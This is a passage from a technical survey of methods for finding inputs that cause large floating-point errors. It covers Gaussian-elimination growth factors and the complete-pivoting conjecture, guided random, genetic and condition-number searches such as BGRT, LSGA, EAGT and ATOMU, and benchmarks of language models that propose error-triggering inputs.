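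In other experiments the objective measured actual rounding errors. For a fast matrix-inversion method due to Strassen, the search found a well-conditioned matrix with a relative residual of 0.84, where a stable method would give about 10⁻¹⁶. When the code solved a linear system by computing the inverse and multiplying by it, the search found a relative residual of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹. With Gaussian elimination and partial pivoting, the search from the same starting point never found a residual above 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. This is some evidence in favor of Gaussian elimination, although a search that stops at a local maximum cannot prove that no worse input exists.

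### The complete-pivoting conjecture

Complete pivoting was harder to understand. In 1961 the numerical analyst James Wilkinson proved an upper bound on its growth factor, which is about 31 for a 13 by 13 matrix and 3,500 for a 100 by 100 one. The growth seen in actual matrices was far smaller. Random matrices have an average growth of roughly √n, and in 1965 Wilkinson wrote that nobody had found an n by n matrix with growth above n. Within a few years, others were calling this a conjecture. Edelman and Urschel (2023) trace the history in *Some New Results on the Maximum Growth Factor in Gaussian Elimination* and conclude that Wilkinson never stated it as a conjecture in print.

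Gould (1991), in *On Growth in Gaussian Elimination with Complete Pivoting*, treated the question as an optimization problem. He maximized the last pivot and made every entry at every stage of the elimination a separate variable, 819 of them for a 13 by 13 matrix. Constraints tied these variables together:

- each stage must follow from the previous one by an elimination step;
- the first pivot is 1, and no original entry exceeds 1 in size;
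- at each later stage, no entry exceeds the pivot in size.

He solved the problem with LANCELOT, a package for large constrained problems that he had helped to write. He restarted it from many points because the problem has many local maxima. For n = 13, the search found a matrix with growth 13.0205. It also found matrices with growth greater than n for n = 14, 15 and 16.

Gould reported that these matrices were sensitive to rounding. He sometimes had to rerun the optimizer in extended precision on a Cray supercomputer. Rounding the results to 16 decimal places often produced a matrix that broke the pivoting rule, and he then adjusted the values by eye until the matrix satisfied the rule in double precision.

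### The check in exact arithmetic

Edelman and two students repeated the calculation with exact fractions and found that the growth factor of Gould's matrix was 7.355 (Edelman, 1992, *The Complete Pivoting Conjecture for Gaussian Elimination is False*).

The two calculations diverge at the sixth pivot. In exact arithmetic, the entry in the pivot position is 2.30386999999999993979, and another entry has size 2.30387000000000004101. They differ by 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, less than a quarter of an ulp at that size. In Gould's double-precision run the two entries came out equal, so the pivot stayed in place. In exact arithmetic, the slightly larger entry becomes the pivot, which changes the rest of the elimination.

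| Matrix | Arithmetic | Order of pivots | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould's | Double precision | Complete pivoting | 13.0205 |
| Gould's | Exact | Complete pivoting | 7.355 |
| Gould's | Exact | Same as in double precision | 13.0205 |
| Edelman's adjusted version | Exact | Complete pivoting | 13.02 |

Floating-point arithmetic had computed the sizes of the pivots very accurately, and its value for the last one agrees with the exact value to about 16 digits. But a single comparison was wrong, so the elimination did not follow the order that complete pivoting requires, and Gould's matrix was not a counterexample to the conjecture.

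The conjecture was still false. Edelman lowered one entry of the matrix from 1 to 1 − 10⁻⁷, which reversed the near-tie and gave a growth of 13.02 in exact arithmetic. Mathematica and Maple gave matching results. Earlier attempts at a repair had failed, and the group had begun to wonder whether the conjecture might be true. A 25 by 25 matrix from Gould had the same problem. Its growth was 32.99 in floating point but 9.4 in exact arithmetic, and Edelman raised the exact growth to 32.99 by changing five entries by less than 10⁻¹⁴ each.

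An optimizer makes this kind of failure likely. The pivoting rule allows no entry to be larger than the pivot, and maximization drives many entries to that limit. In Gould's double-precision run, the largest other entry was within one part in ten million of the pivot at every step. When entries are this close, rounding can decide which one becomes the pivot. Random matrices almost never produce such close ties. A record value from a floating-point search needs to be confirmed by a more exact calculation, as do the GSL errors that FPDebug reported.

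### From floating-point results to proofs

Edelman had asked whether a matrix with large growth in floating point always has a close neighbour with the same growth in exact arithmetic. Three decades later, Edelman and Urschel built an automatic repair into their search. They used Gould's formulation with modern software and ran 64 random starting matrices in parallel. Their program then converted the best result to exact fractions and carried out the elimination without swaps. Working backwards from the last step, it enlarged the pivot's row and column just enough wherever another entry was too big. This repair keeps the last pivot the same but might increase the first slightly, so it can slightly reduce the growth, but the result is a rigorous lower bound.

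They did this for every size up to 75 and for 100:

| n | Gould, double precision | Edelman and Urschel, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.53 | 9.96 |
| 11 | 10.46 | 11.05 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.55 |
| 13 | 13.02 | 13.76 |
| 16 | 18.06 | 18.46 |
| 25 | 32.99 | 33.67 |
| 52 | | 104.61 |
| 100 | | 331.71 |

The conjecture thus already fails at n = 11. For n = 10, extensive searches found no growth above 9.96, which suggests that 11 is the smallest size at which it fails but does not prove it. Edelman and Urschel also show that doubling the size of a matrix can at least double the maximum growth. From this and their table they prove that the maximum exceeds 1.0045n for every n above 10, and that it is at least about 3.317n for some arbitrarily large sizes. They suspect that the ratio of maximum growth to n increases without limit. The best known upper bound is still much larger than these lower bounds,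 although *A New Upper Bound For the Growth Factor in Gaussian Elimination* (2023) improved on Wilkinson's.

Another of their theorems compares the two kinds of arithmetic. Let g be the maximum growth factor of n by n matrices in exact arithmetic. If the floating-point format has at least

1 + log₂(5n³g²)

bits of precision, then the maximum in floating point is at most (1 + 1/n) g. The theorem is about maxima. For a single matrix the two growth factors can be far apart, as 13.02 and 7.355 show, but the floating-point elimination then closely follows the exact elimination of some nearby matrix.

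The full version of the theorem gives a much tighter limit for small matrices. With Wilkinson's bound in place of the unknown maxima, the double-precision maximum for n = 13 can exceed the exact maximum by less than one part in 10¹¹. Gould's value of 13.0205 therefore implies that some 13 by 13 matrix has exact growth above 13, even though his own matrix does not, but no theorem known in 1991 justified that inference.

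Even for n = 5, the maximum growth is still unknown. Optimizers have returned 4.1325… since 1988. In *The largest 5th pivot may be the root of a 61st degree polynomial*, Chen, Edelman and Urschel (2026) used only the optimizer's list of constraints that held with equality and solved the resulting equations exactly. They found that 4.1325… is a root of a polynomial of degree 61 and proved that it is the maximum among matrices with that pattern of equalities. There are too many other patterns to check. For 5 by 5 matrices in general, they proved only that the growth is at most 4.84, slightly below the 4.94 bound that had stood since the 1960s.

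## Guided random and genetic search

Higham's direct search started from one matrix and changed it step by step. The tools in this section instead draw many inputs from given ranges and use the measured errors to decide where to draw the next ones. They treat the program largely as a black box, running it and comparing the output with a reference. The simplest method of this kind, unguided random search, draws inputs until time runs out and keeps the one with the largest error. It is the usual baseline for the others.

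The main alternative to search is static analysis, which derives an upper bound on the error from the code without running it. Such a bound can be uselessly high. Chiang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Search for Inputs Causing High Floating-point Errors*, give an example with three inputs a, b and c between 1 and 2:

(a + b − c) + (b + c − a) + (c + a − b)

This sum equals a + b + c, so it lies between 3 and 6. Interval arithmetic that treats the three bracketed terms as independent gives a range of 0 to 9. Because that range includes zero, the analysis tool Gappa reports an infinite relative error. A search instead finds a concrete input and measures its error, which gives a lower bound on the maximum error.

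### Halving the input ranges

Chiang and colleagues built a tool called S3FP, whose main method is binary guided random testing (BGRT). The user gives a range for each input, and together the ranges form a box. In each round, BGRT

1. halves every range and forms several smaller boxes from the halves;
2. runs the program on a fixed number of random inputs from each smaller box, and scores the box by the highest error;
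3. moves to the box with the highest score;
4. sometimes, at random, returns to the original box, so that it can leave a poor region.

Suppose a program computes x² − y in double precision for x between 0 and 4 and y between 8 and 16. The subtraction magnifies the rounding error in x² by a factor of x² / |x² − y|, so errors are large only near the curve y = x². The table shows two rounds with two samples per box. It lists the larger magnification factor in each box because the measured error is roughly proportional to that factor.

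| Round | Range of x | Range of y | Samples (x, y) | Larger factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 8 to 12 | (0.7, 9.1), (1.8, 8.6) | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 12 to 16 | (1.1, 15.2), (1.6, 13.0) | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 8 to 12 | (2.3, 11.0), (3.1, 9.9) | 33 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 12 to 16 | (2.6, 14.5), (3.8, 13.6) | 17 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 10 | (2.2, 9.5), (2.9, 8.3) | 76 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 10 to 12 | (2.7, 10.6), (2.4, 11.3) | 2.2 |
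| 2 | 3 to 4 | 8 to 10 | (3.6, 8.8), (3.1, 9.4) | 46 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 10 to 12 | (3.3, 11.0), (3.9, 10.2) | 99 |

BGRT moves to the box with x from 2 to 4 and y from 8 to 12 after the first round, and to the box with x from 3 to 4 and y from 10 to 12 after the second. Each halving brings the samples about twice as close to the curve, so the error roughly doubles per round. If no round discards the curve, the relative error passes 0.1% after about 40 rounds, which take between 300 and 400 runs. Fewer than one in ten trillion random samples from the original box would have an error that large.

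This estimate assumes plain relative error. S3FP sets a floor of 0.001 on the denominator, so in this example its score would stop rising once x² was within 0.001 of y.

Four boxes cover every combination of halves for two inputs, but 2,048 inputs have 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, and BGRT tries only a few of them. It tests the box of all upper halves and the box of all lower halves. It then splits the inputs at random into two groups and tests two more boxes, one with the upper halves for the first group and the lower halves for the second, and one with the halves swapped. It repeats the random split and its two tests a set number of times.

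The method works only if a few samples are enough to tell a good box from a bad one. Chiang and colleagues illustrate this with a routine from a combustion simulation, using nine inputs. Ten samples from one small box gave a highest error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and ten from another gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. After a million samples from each, the highest errors were 1.6 × 10⁻³ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Ten samples from each box were therefore enough to identify the better one, and even a million samples from the worse box found a smaller error than the first ten from the better box.

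### S3FP's results

Chiang and colleagues compared BGRT with unguided search and two established optimization methods. Iterated local search evaluates a box and then tries its neighbours, which keep most of the ranges and move the others. Particle swarm optimization keeps a group of candidates and uses the scores of the whole group to choose the next one. Both methods did worse than BGRT, and the researchers suggest this is because neither concentrates on ever smaller boxes.

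In 48 experiments, BGRT found the highest error in 39, iterated local search in five, unguided search in three and particle swarms in one. BGRT beat unguided search in 45 of the 48. The programs did their arithmetic in single precision, and the references used 64 or 128 bits. Three of the programs show how much the benefit varied when each search had an hour:

| Program | Number of inputs | Runs in the hour | Unguided search, two trials | BGRT, two trials |
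|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, one number at a time | 2,048 | 610,000 to 650,000 | 0.11 and 0.074 | 44.2 and 6.8 |
| LU decomposition | 1,440,000 | 1,440 to 1,630 | 0.0008 and 0.0030 | 0.053 and 0.021 |
| Large Fourier transform | 524,288 | 830 to 870 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The summation adds numbers between −100 and 100. Its relative error is largest when the running total grows large but the final sum is near zero. BGRT can produce this by choosing the positive half of the range for some inputs and the negative half for others, which independent random draws seldom do. Because the denominator of the relative error has a minimum value, a score of 44.2 means that the sum was off by at least 0.044.

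On LU decomposition, which factors a matrix into triangular matrices by Gaussian elimination, the guided search found errors 7 to 65 times as large as random sampling did, even with far fewer runs than inputs. On the Fourier transform, it found no larger relative errors than random sampling did. Chiang and colleagues point to the tiny share of the input space that 850 runs can cover, but the LU matrix had nearly three times as many inputs, so the program's structure evidently matters as well as its size.

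The 48 experiments provide less evidence than 48 independent ones would. They cover eight routines at several sizes, with two trials each and limits on either time or runs. Many figures are identical in the time-limited and run-limited comparisons, so the same trials seem to be counted twice. All three of BGRT's losses to unguided search come from QR decomposition, another matrix factorization, and two of the three have the same figures. The researchers also tuned the guided methods' settings by hand and kept the best ones. Still, duplicated counts can't explain the wide margins in the summation and LU trials.

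S3FP can also compare algorithms. With a million runs per search, the highest error BGRT found was 44.2 for adding numbers one at a time, 0.97 for adding them in pairs, and 0.30 for Kahan summation, which uses an extra variable to carry forward what each addition rounds off. This ranking agrees with theory, so there is some reason to trust the same comparison for algorithms that nobody has analysed.

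### A genetic algorithm for exponents

BGRT halves ranges by value, so it would split the range from 2 to 32 at 17, although half of the floating-point numbers in that range lie below 8. Chiang and colleagues tried splitting by the count of floating-point numbers, but their early results were inconclusive. Zou and colleagues' 2015 algorithm searches over exponents directly.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, scores each by its fitness, and makes new candidates by altering the better ones. Here the fitness is the relative error that FPDebug measures. Zou and colleagues started from their finding, described earlier, that few exponents but many significands cause large errors. With one of those exponents, a random significand has a good chance of causing a large error, so the search can concentrate on the exponent.

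They also noticed that exponents close to the worst ones often gave moderately higher errors. For the error function erf, the error had a small peak near exponent field 1000 and a large one near 1023, the value for numbers between 1 and 2. A search that reaches the small peak can then move to the large one. This example is unreliable, however, because its large errors are the false ones from FPDebug described earlier.

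The result is the locality-sensitive genetic algorithm (LSGA). For a program with one input it works as follows:

1. **Initial population.** LSGA draws 100 exponents, spread over all orders of magnitude but five times as densely within 64 of the middle value. That dense region covers numbers from roughly 10⁻¹⁹ to 10¹⁹ and receives about a quarter of the draws. Each exponent gets a random sign and significand.
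2. **Selection.** LSGA sorts the population into groups whose errors differ by at most a factor of a hundred. It picks the group with the largest errors with probability 0.6, and otherwise considers the next group with the same probability, and so on. It then takes a random member of the chosen group.
3. **Mutation.** LSGA adds a small random number to the exponent, typically about 2 near the middle and 5 elsewhere. It draws a completely new significand and flips the sign one time in ten.
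4. **Repetition.** The new input joins the population and the old one stays. After 100 mutations, LSGA returns the input with the largest error.

The grouping prevents a single high-error input from dominating the search. In roulette-wheel selection, the common alternative, an input's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. An input with an error of 10⁻³ would then be selected almost every time over inputs with errors around 10⁻¹⁵, and the rest of the range would go unexplored. With groups, about 40% of selections still go elsewhere.

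Standard genetic algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Zou and colleagues dropped it because they found no sensible way to combine two exponents. For example, if inputs near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ both cause large errors, there is no reason to expect an input near 1 to do so.

They tested LSGA on 154 GSL functions with one to four inputs. Each method had 200 runs per function, or about a minute:

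| | LSGA | Standard genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions where it found the largest error | 105 | 24 | 11 |
| Potential bugs | 18 | 7 | 5 |

The two methods tied on the remaining 14 functions. LSGA's lead was often small. It found an error more than ten times as large as random search did in 55 functions, while random search found one more than ten times as large as LSGA did in three. In the other 96, the errors they found were within a factor of ten of each other.

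The standard genetic algorithm was also a weak baseline. It flipped each bit of a new input with probability 0.1, which left all 11 exponent bits unchanged only 31% of the time. Most offspring therefore lost the order of magnitude that had made their parents promising. The comparison supports treating exponents and significands differently, but does not show how LSGA would compare with a well-tuned genetic algorithm.

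LSGA reported errors above 0.1% in 59 functions. Large errors may be unavoidable in some calculations, so Zou and colleagues used a stricter test for potential bugs. Many GSL functions return an estimate of their own absolute error, and the test flagged any input whose measured error was more than ten times that estimate. Eighteen functions had such inputs, but 16 of them were the false alarms described earlier.

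### A function where random search suffices

Random search produced the largest error in 11 functions, and for the spherical Bessel function j₁ it found a relative error of 109. The function is

j₁(x) = sin x / x² − cos x / x

GSL uses a short series when |x| is below 0.25 and evaluates (sin x / x − cos x) / x otherwise. Zou and colleagues calculated that 50.14% of all doubles use the second formula. They then drew 100 random inputs from that group and found that 15 had a relative error above 1. About 7.5% of all doubles therefore cause an error this large, and the chance that 200 random draws miss them all is less than one in a million.

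They attribute the errors to cancellation when x is large and cos x is close to zero. This can hardly explain errors in 15% of the samples, because if the sine and cosine were accurate to nearly the last bit, the result would be off by more than 100% only when cos x was extraordinarily close to zero. A more likely cause is that GSL's sine and cosine lose accuracy for very large arguments. The 2017 paper by Yi and colleagues cites bug reports of high errors in many GSL functions for inputs above about 823,550.

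Most doubles of magnitude 0.25 or more are far beyond that limit, because a random bit pattern is as likely to land near 10²⁰⁰ as near 1. A tester who drew x uniformly between 0 and 100 would not find this fault. Random search is therefore enough when bad inputs fill a sizeable part of the distribution it samples from. The same bug reports contradict LSGA's rule that bad exponents form a narrow band near the middle.

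### Wide ranges and local maxima

Zou and colleagues also ran BGRT and LSGA on six textbook programs, two numerically stable and four unstable. LSGA found relative errors of about 1 in two of the unstable programs and 8 × 10⁷⁶ in a third. BGRT's highest error across all six was 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it could not distinguish the stable programs from the unstable ones.

Yi and colleagues investigated why BGRT can fail so badly. Each round discards most of the current box based on a few samples, and if the discarded part contained the worst inputs, only a restart can recover them. They showed the effect of the search range with a fifth-degree polynomial, which they called the Bell polynomial. BGRT found huge errors for x between −170 and 170, but nothing worse than 3 ulps for x between −1.7 × 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹⁰, even though the wider range includes all the same bad inputs.

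The polynomial's zeros are all within a few units of the origin. Starting from the wider range, BGRT needs about 35 correct choices in a row to narrow its interval to one unit. Nearly every sample along the way is in the millions or billions, where the highest power dominates and the error is an ulp or two, so the errors give BGRT almost no information about which half to keep.

Yi and colleagues proposed Error Analysis Guided Testing (EAGT) to avoid this. It uses the approximation

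error in ulps ≈ B × C, with C = |f′(x)| × ulp(x) / ulp(f(x))

C is a condition number in ulps, the number of ulps the result moves when the input moves by one ulp. B is the number of ulps the input would have to change for the exact function to give the program's answer. B depends on the code and is hard to compute. EAGT estimates C by taking a numerical derivative of the ordinary double-precision program, so it needs no reference result at this stage.

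The function x² − 2 shows how C guides the search. C is about 5 at x = 1.2 and about 93,000 at x = 1.4142, where the result is close to zero and so its ulp is small. C rises well before the search reaches √2.

EAGT divides the range into intervals that contain equal numbers of doubles, except that it treats −1 to 1 as a single interval because about half of all doubles lie there. It samples C in every interval and measures the true error only at the 100 inputs with the largest C. It then ranks the intervals by those errors and searches more finely around the worst inputs. EAGT discards no interval before sampling it, so it is less likely than BGRT to discard the right region early.

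In tests on 12 GSL functions, EAGT's average highest error exceeded BGRT's in 11. The table gives averages in ulps, over ten trials for the polynomial and 100 for the GSL functions:

| Function | Input range | Random | BGRT | EAGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell polynomial | −170 to 170 | 14,400 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bell polynomial | ±1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 | 3 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bessel J₁ | 0 to 1.7 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 26,900 | 462 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
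| Cosine integral | 0 to 823,549 | 19 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gamma | −168 to 168 | 612 | 556 | 620 |
| Logarithm of gamma | 0 to 1,000 | 66 | 3,030 | 2,900 |

A single search can miss large errors even when the average over many trials is high. For the cosine integral, BGRT's average was 3.5 × 10¹⁷ ulps but its median was 3. More than half of its 100 trials found almost no error, while a few found a very large one. It is therefore worth running such a tool several times before concluding that a function is accurate.

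The comparison is somewhat tilted towards EAGT. Yi and colleagues stopped BGRT when further iterations no longer changed its output, so on one Legendre polynomial it ran for about one second, compared with five for EAGT. EAGT's lead was less than a factor of ten on five of the 11 functions. All the test functions had one input, whereas BGRT did best on sums and matrices with thousands of inputs. Dividing every input's range as EAGT does would produce far too many boxes for such programs.

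### Later black-box tools

*Efficient Automated Repair of High Floating-Point Errors in Numerical Libraries* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes AutoRNP, a tool that finds high errors with the same group's next search method, DEMC, and then repairs them. To make a repair, AutoRNP derives an approximation of the exact mathematical function and turns it into a patch for the program. This can help where no rearrangement of the formula would, for example when the function is ill-conditioned near a zero.

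AutoRNP repaired 19 of 20 GSL programs, meaning that every randomly sampled point met the accuracy requirement. This is strong evidence of a repair only if the samples came from the narrow regions where the original program failed, because samples from the whole input range would probably have missed the original errors too.

DEMC is slow because it measures many errors against a reference. ATOMU, the 2020 tool of Zou and colleagues, is faster because it searches without a reference, using information from inside the program. RADE, a black-box method from 2022, saves time by using ranking analysis to shrink the input range quickly and running search algorithms only on what remains. Its developers reported that, on 88 GSL functions, it ran 5.25 times as fast as DEMC and found more high errors than either DEMC or ATOMU, but papers differ in how they rank these tools.

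Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors* that all these searches succeed only when a sample lands close to a bad input, and even then may not reach it. The x² − y example suggests that the severity of this weakness depends on how the error varies across the inputs. Halving closes the remaining distance quickly if the error grows steadily towards the worst inputs. But if the error stays flat until very close to them, as with the Bell polynomial on a wide range, measured errors can't guide the search, which then needs either dense sampling or some knowledge of the function.

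### Inputs proposed by language models

A language model might supply such knowledge, since it can read the code and was trained on textbook examples of cancellation. *LLM4FP* (2025) applies a model to a related task, writing whole programs whose results differ between compilers or optimization levels. It found more than twice as many inconsistencies as Varity, an earlier program generator.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 17 models named the kinds of error present in short C programs. The F1 score used combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Recent models scored above 0.90 overall. The average across all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero but 0.61 for cancellation, the error that matters most to the searches in this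 section.

Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, had models propose the inputs themselves. They used 21 programs for sums, matrix operations and weighted statistics, translated from C to Python to make it harder for a model to recall known bad inputs. The procedure for each program was:

1. Draw random inputs for a fixed time and keep the worst.
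2. Split the input variables at random into two groups, and fix one group at its best values so far.
3. Give the model the code, the fixed values and the best error so far, and ask it for values of the other variables.
4. Measure the error against a 256-bit calculation and report it in the next prompt.
5. After ten attempts without improvement, leave fewer variables free. Stop after an hour.

The design follows FPGen, a tool that fills in the free variables by symbolic execution, which treats them as unknowns and solves for values that would cause a large error. Counting the programs in which each method exceeded a relative error of 0.1% gives this comparison:

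| Method | Programs with an error above 0.1%, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 10 |
| FPGen | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 |
| S3FP | 1 |
| Random search | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that language models complement FPGen but do not replace it. The results support the claim of complementarity well, because FPGen found significant errors in three programs where every model failed, and the models found them in four where FPGen failed. Whether the models could replace FPGen is less clear by this count, because Phi4 alone did slightly better than FPGen. Surprisingly, the smallest open model beat Claude Opus 4.8, but with one result per model and program, chance could account for part of the difference.

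The models did well on long statistical formulas, where a degenerate input, such as one that makes a variance vanish, is enough to cause a large error. They did worse on simple operations. For the dot product of two vectors, the best model reached a relative error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for FPGen. A large error there requires products that cancel in nearly all their digits, and the models have to guess such inputs rather than calculate them as a solver can.

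Some of the models' largest scores come from inputs whose exact result is near zero. For one weighted average of absolute deviations, Claude Opus 4.8 found an input with a relative error of 1.8 × 10³⁸, while FPGen's best was 1. The difference matters little, because a relative error of 1 already leaves no correct digits.

The approach requires a lot of computation. The experiment used about 380,000 prompts, roughly 4,500 for each combination of model and program. LSGA used 200 runs per function, and S3FP ran its summation program over 600,000 times in an hour. A model's proposals therefore have to be much better than random ones to justify the computation. They were for QR decomposition, where Phi4 and GPT-OSS both found relative errors above 10²² and FPGen found none above 10⁻¹³.

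## Search guided by condition numbers

Most tools in the previous section need a slow reference calculation to score inputs. EAGT avoids some of that work by estimating the condition number of the whole function from the program's own outputs. Zou and colleagues (2020) point out two weaknesses in this approach. The estimate subtracts the outputs at two nearby inputs and divides by the tiny distance between them, which magnifies any error in the outputs. A function's condition number can also be small at inputs where the program's result is badly wrong, as with (1 − cos x)/x² near zero.

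The tool ATOMU computes the condition number of each operation inside the program. Ordinary double precision is enough for this, so the search doesn't need a higher-precision reference result.

### Atomic conditions

Suppose that an operation such as a cosine receives a number with relative error ε_in. The operation multiplies this error by its condition number and adds a rounding error of its own:

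ε_out = ε_in × Γ + μ

Zou and colleagues call Γ the atomic condition of the operation. An operation with two operands has one atomic condition for each:

ε_out = ε_x × Γ_x + ε_y × Γ_y + μ

The new error μ is at most about 2 ulps, so a single operation can turn a tiny error into a large one only if Γ is large. Each basic operation has a short formula for Γ. The table leaves out minus signs, because only the size matters:

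| Operation | Atomic condition | Where it is large |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | x/(x + y) and y/(x + y) | x close to −y |
| x − y | x/(x − y) and y/(x − y) | x close to y |
| x × y, x ÷ y | 1 for each operand | nowhere |
| √x | 0.5 | nowhere |
| sin x | x cot x | near non-zero multiples of π |
| cos x | x tan x | near odd multiples of π/2 |
| tan x | x/(sin x cos x) | near non-zero multiples of π/2 |
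| arcsin x | x/(√(1 − x²) arcsin x) | near 1 and −1 |
| ln x | 1/ln x | near 1 |
| eˣ | x | large x, but at most about 710 |
| xʸ | y for the base, y ln x for the exponent | large y, or x near 0 |

The exponential function overflows before its atomic condition can exceed about 710, which is too small to cause a large error on its own. Large errors therefore come mainly from additions and subtractions that cancel, trigonometric functions near their zeros or poles, and logarithms near 1.

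For (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 10⁻⁷, the atomic conditions account for the errors that the shadow execution measured earlier:

| Operation | Atomic condition | Magnified old error | New error | Error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 − cos x | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x × x | 1 | 0 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| (1 − cos x) / x² | 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

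The input counts as exact, so the cosine has no input error to magnify. The subtraction multiplies the cosine's rounding error by 2.0 × 10¹⁴ and, by Sterbenz's theorem, adds no new rounding error. The division passes the error on unchanged.

The final error is as small as 0.08% partly by luck. The rounding error of a cosine just below 1 can be as large as 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and here it is fourteen times smaller. At neighbouring inputs the final error varies between almost nothing and 1.1%, while the atomic condition of the subtraction barely changes, so a search can follow the atomic condition more easily than the error.

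In a longer program, each rounding error travels to the output along one or more paths, and every operation on a path multiplies it by an atomic condition. The relative error of the final result is therefore a sum over all operations:

final error = sum of (μ of the operation × its total magnification on the way to the output)

The total magnification is the sum over all paths of the product of the atomic conditions along each path. ATOMU searches for inputs that make a single atomic condition very large, rather than calculating this sum.

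### ATOMU's search

ATOMU compiles the program with extra code that records the operands of every floating-point operation. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 random inputs, spread evenly over the floating-point numbers, and compute all the atomic conditions for each.
2. Take one operation whose atomic condition can become large, such as a subtraction.
3. Rank the inputs by the atomic condition of that operation, and pick one at random with a preference for high ranks.
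4. Multiply the chosen input by a random factor close to 1, run the program on the result, and add it to the ranking.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times, while the typical change shrinks from 1% to one part in 10¹³.
6. Report the best input if its atomic condition exceeds 10, and go on to the next operation.

The small factors in step 4 rarely change an input's size much, so the random sample has to include inputs of the right order of magnitude. It contains about 24 inputs for each sign and power of two. Unlike LSGA, ATOMU also refines the significand, so it can approach a narrow range of inputs where cancellation occurs digit by digit.

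An average GSL function contains 90 floating-point operations, 40 of which can have a large atomic condition. ATOMU reports about 12 inputs per function. If there is no reference to check these inputs against, ATOMU ranks them by the number of operations between the one with the large atomic condition and the end of the program, fewest first. Zou and colleagues argue that a late operation lies on more of the paths to the output, so its atomic condition affects more of the final error.

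ATOMU found significant errors in 42 of the 88 one-input GSL functions it was tested on. The largest error in each of the other 46 was below 10⁻⁹, so the two groups were clearly separated. The search took an average of 0.34 seconds per function, during which ATOMU ran the function roughly 500,000 times, judging by its settings. LSGA managed 200 runs in about a minute. Checking ATOMU's reported inputs with mpmath took another 0.09 seconds per function on average. Including this check, ATOMU was about 140 times as fast as LSGA and 1,362 times as fast as DEMC.

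On the 49 functions that both tools covered, ATOMU found significant errors in 28, including all 20 in which DEMC found them. DEMC's errors, measured in ulps, were on average about ten times as large, as expected, since only DEMC tries to maximize the error.

The ranking also worked fairly well. In 31 of the 42 faulty functions, or 74%, the top-ranked input caused a significant error, and in 95% at least one of the top four did. Choosing one input at random from the list would have succeeded in 21% of the functions, and choosing four would have succeeded in 57%.

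Zou and colleagues use the logarithm of the gamma function to explain why DEMC missed some errors. For negative x, GSL computes this function by subtracting another quantity from ln π. At x = −2.457024738220797, the two quantities agree in their first 14 digits, and the subtraction magnifies an error of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 31%. They attribute the miss to the condition number of the whole function being near zero at this input. But the condition number there is around 7 × 10¹⁴, because the exact result is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the curve crosses zero with a slope of about 1.5. DEMC may have had no sample close enough to the crossing.

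The difference between the two kinds of condition number is still useful for repairing errors. *OFP-Repair* (2025) describes a tool that runs ATOMU to find errors, then computes the condition number of the whole function to decide which errors a programmer can repair without extra precision. If that condition number is small, rewriting the formula is enough.

### When a later operation hides the error

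A large atomic condition does not always lead to a large error in the output. Yi and colleagues give a short example in their 2024 paper:

|1 − 3/x²| + 1

ATOMU reports x = 1.732050807568877, which is close to √3. The program computes 3/x² as 1 plus two ulps, so the subtraction gives −4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The exact difference is −3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, a relative error of 19%. But the absolute error is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, and it disappears when the program adds 1. The final result is the double nearest to the exact answer, so ATOMU's report is a false alarm.

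PI-detector can identify such false alarms after a search. Yi and colleagues' tool, FPCC, avoids them during the search by combining the atomic conditions along the whole calculation into a chain condition. The chain condition K of each input and constant is 1. For an operation z with operands x and y, it is

K(z) = Γ_x × K(x) + Γ_y × K(y)

For an operation with one operand, the second term drops out. In the example, the chain condition rises steeply at the subtraction and falls again at the end:

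| Operation | Result | Atomic conditions | Chain condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x × x | about 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 3 / x² | 1 + 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 1 − 3/x² | −4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | both 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| absolute value | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| add 1 | 1 + 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 1 | 5 |

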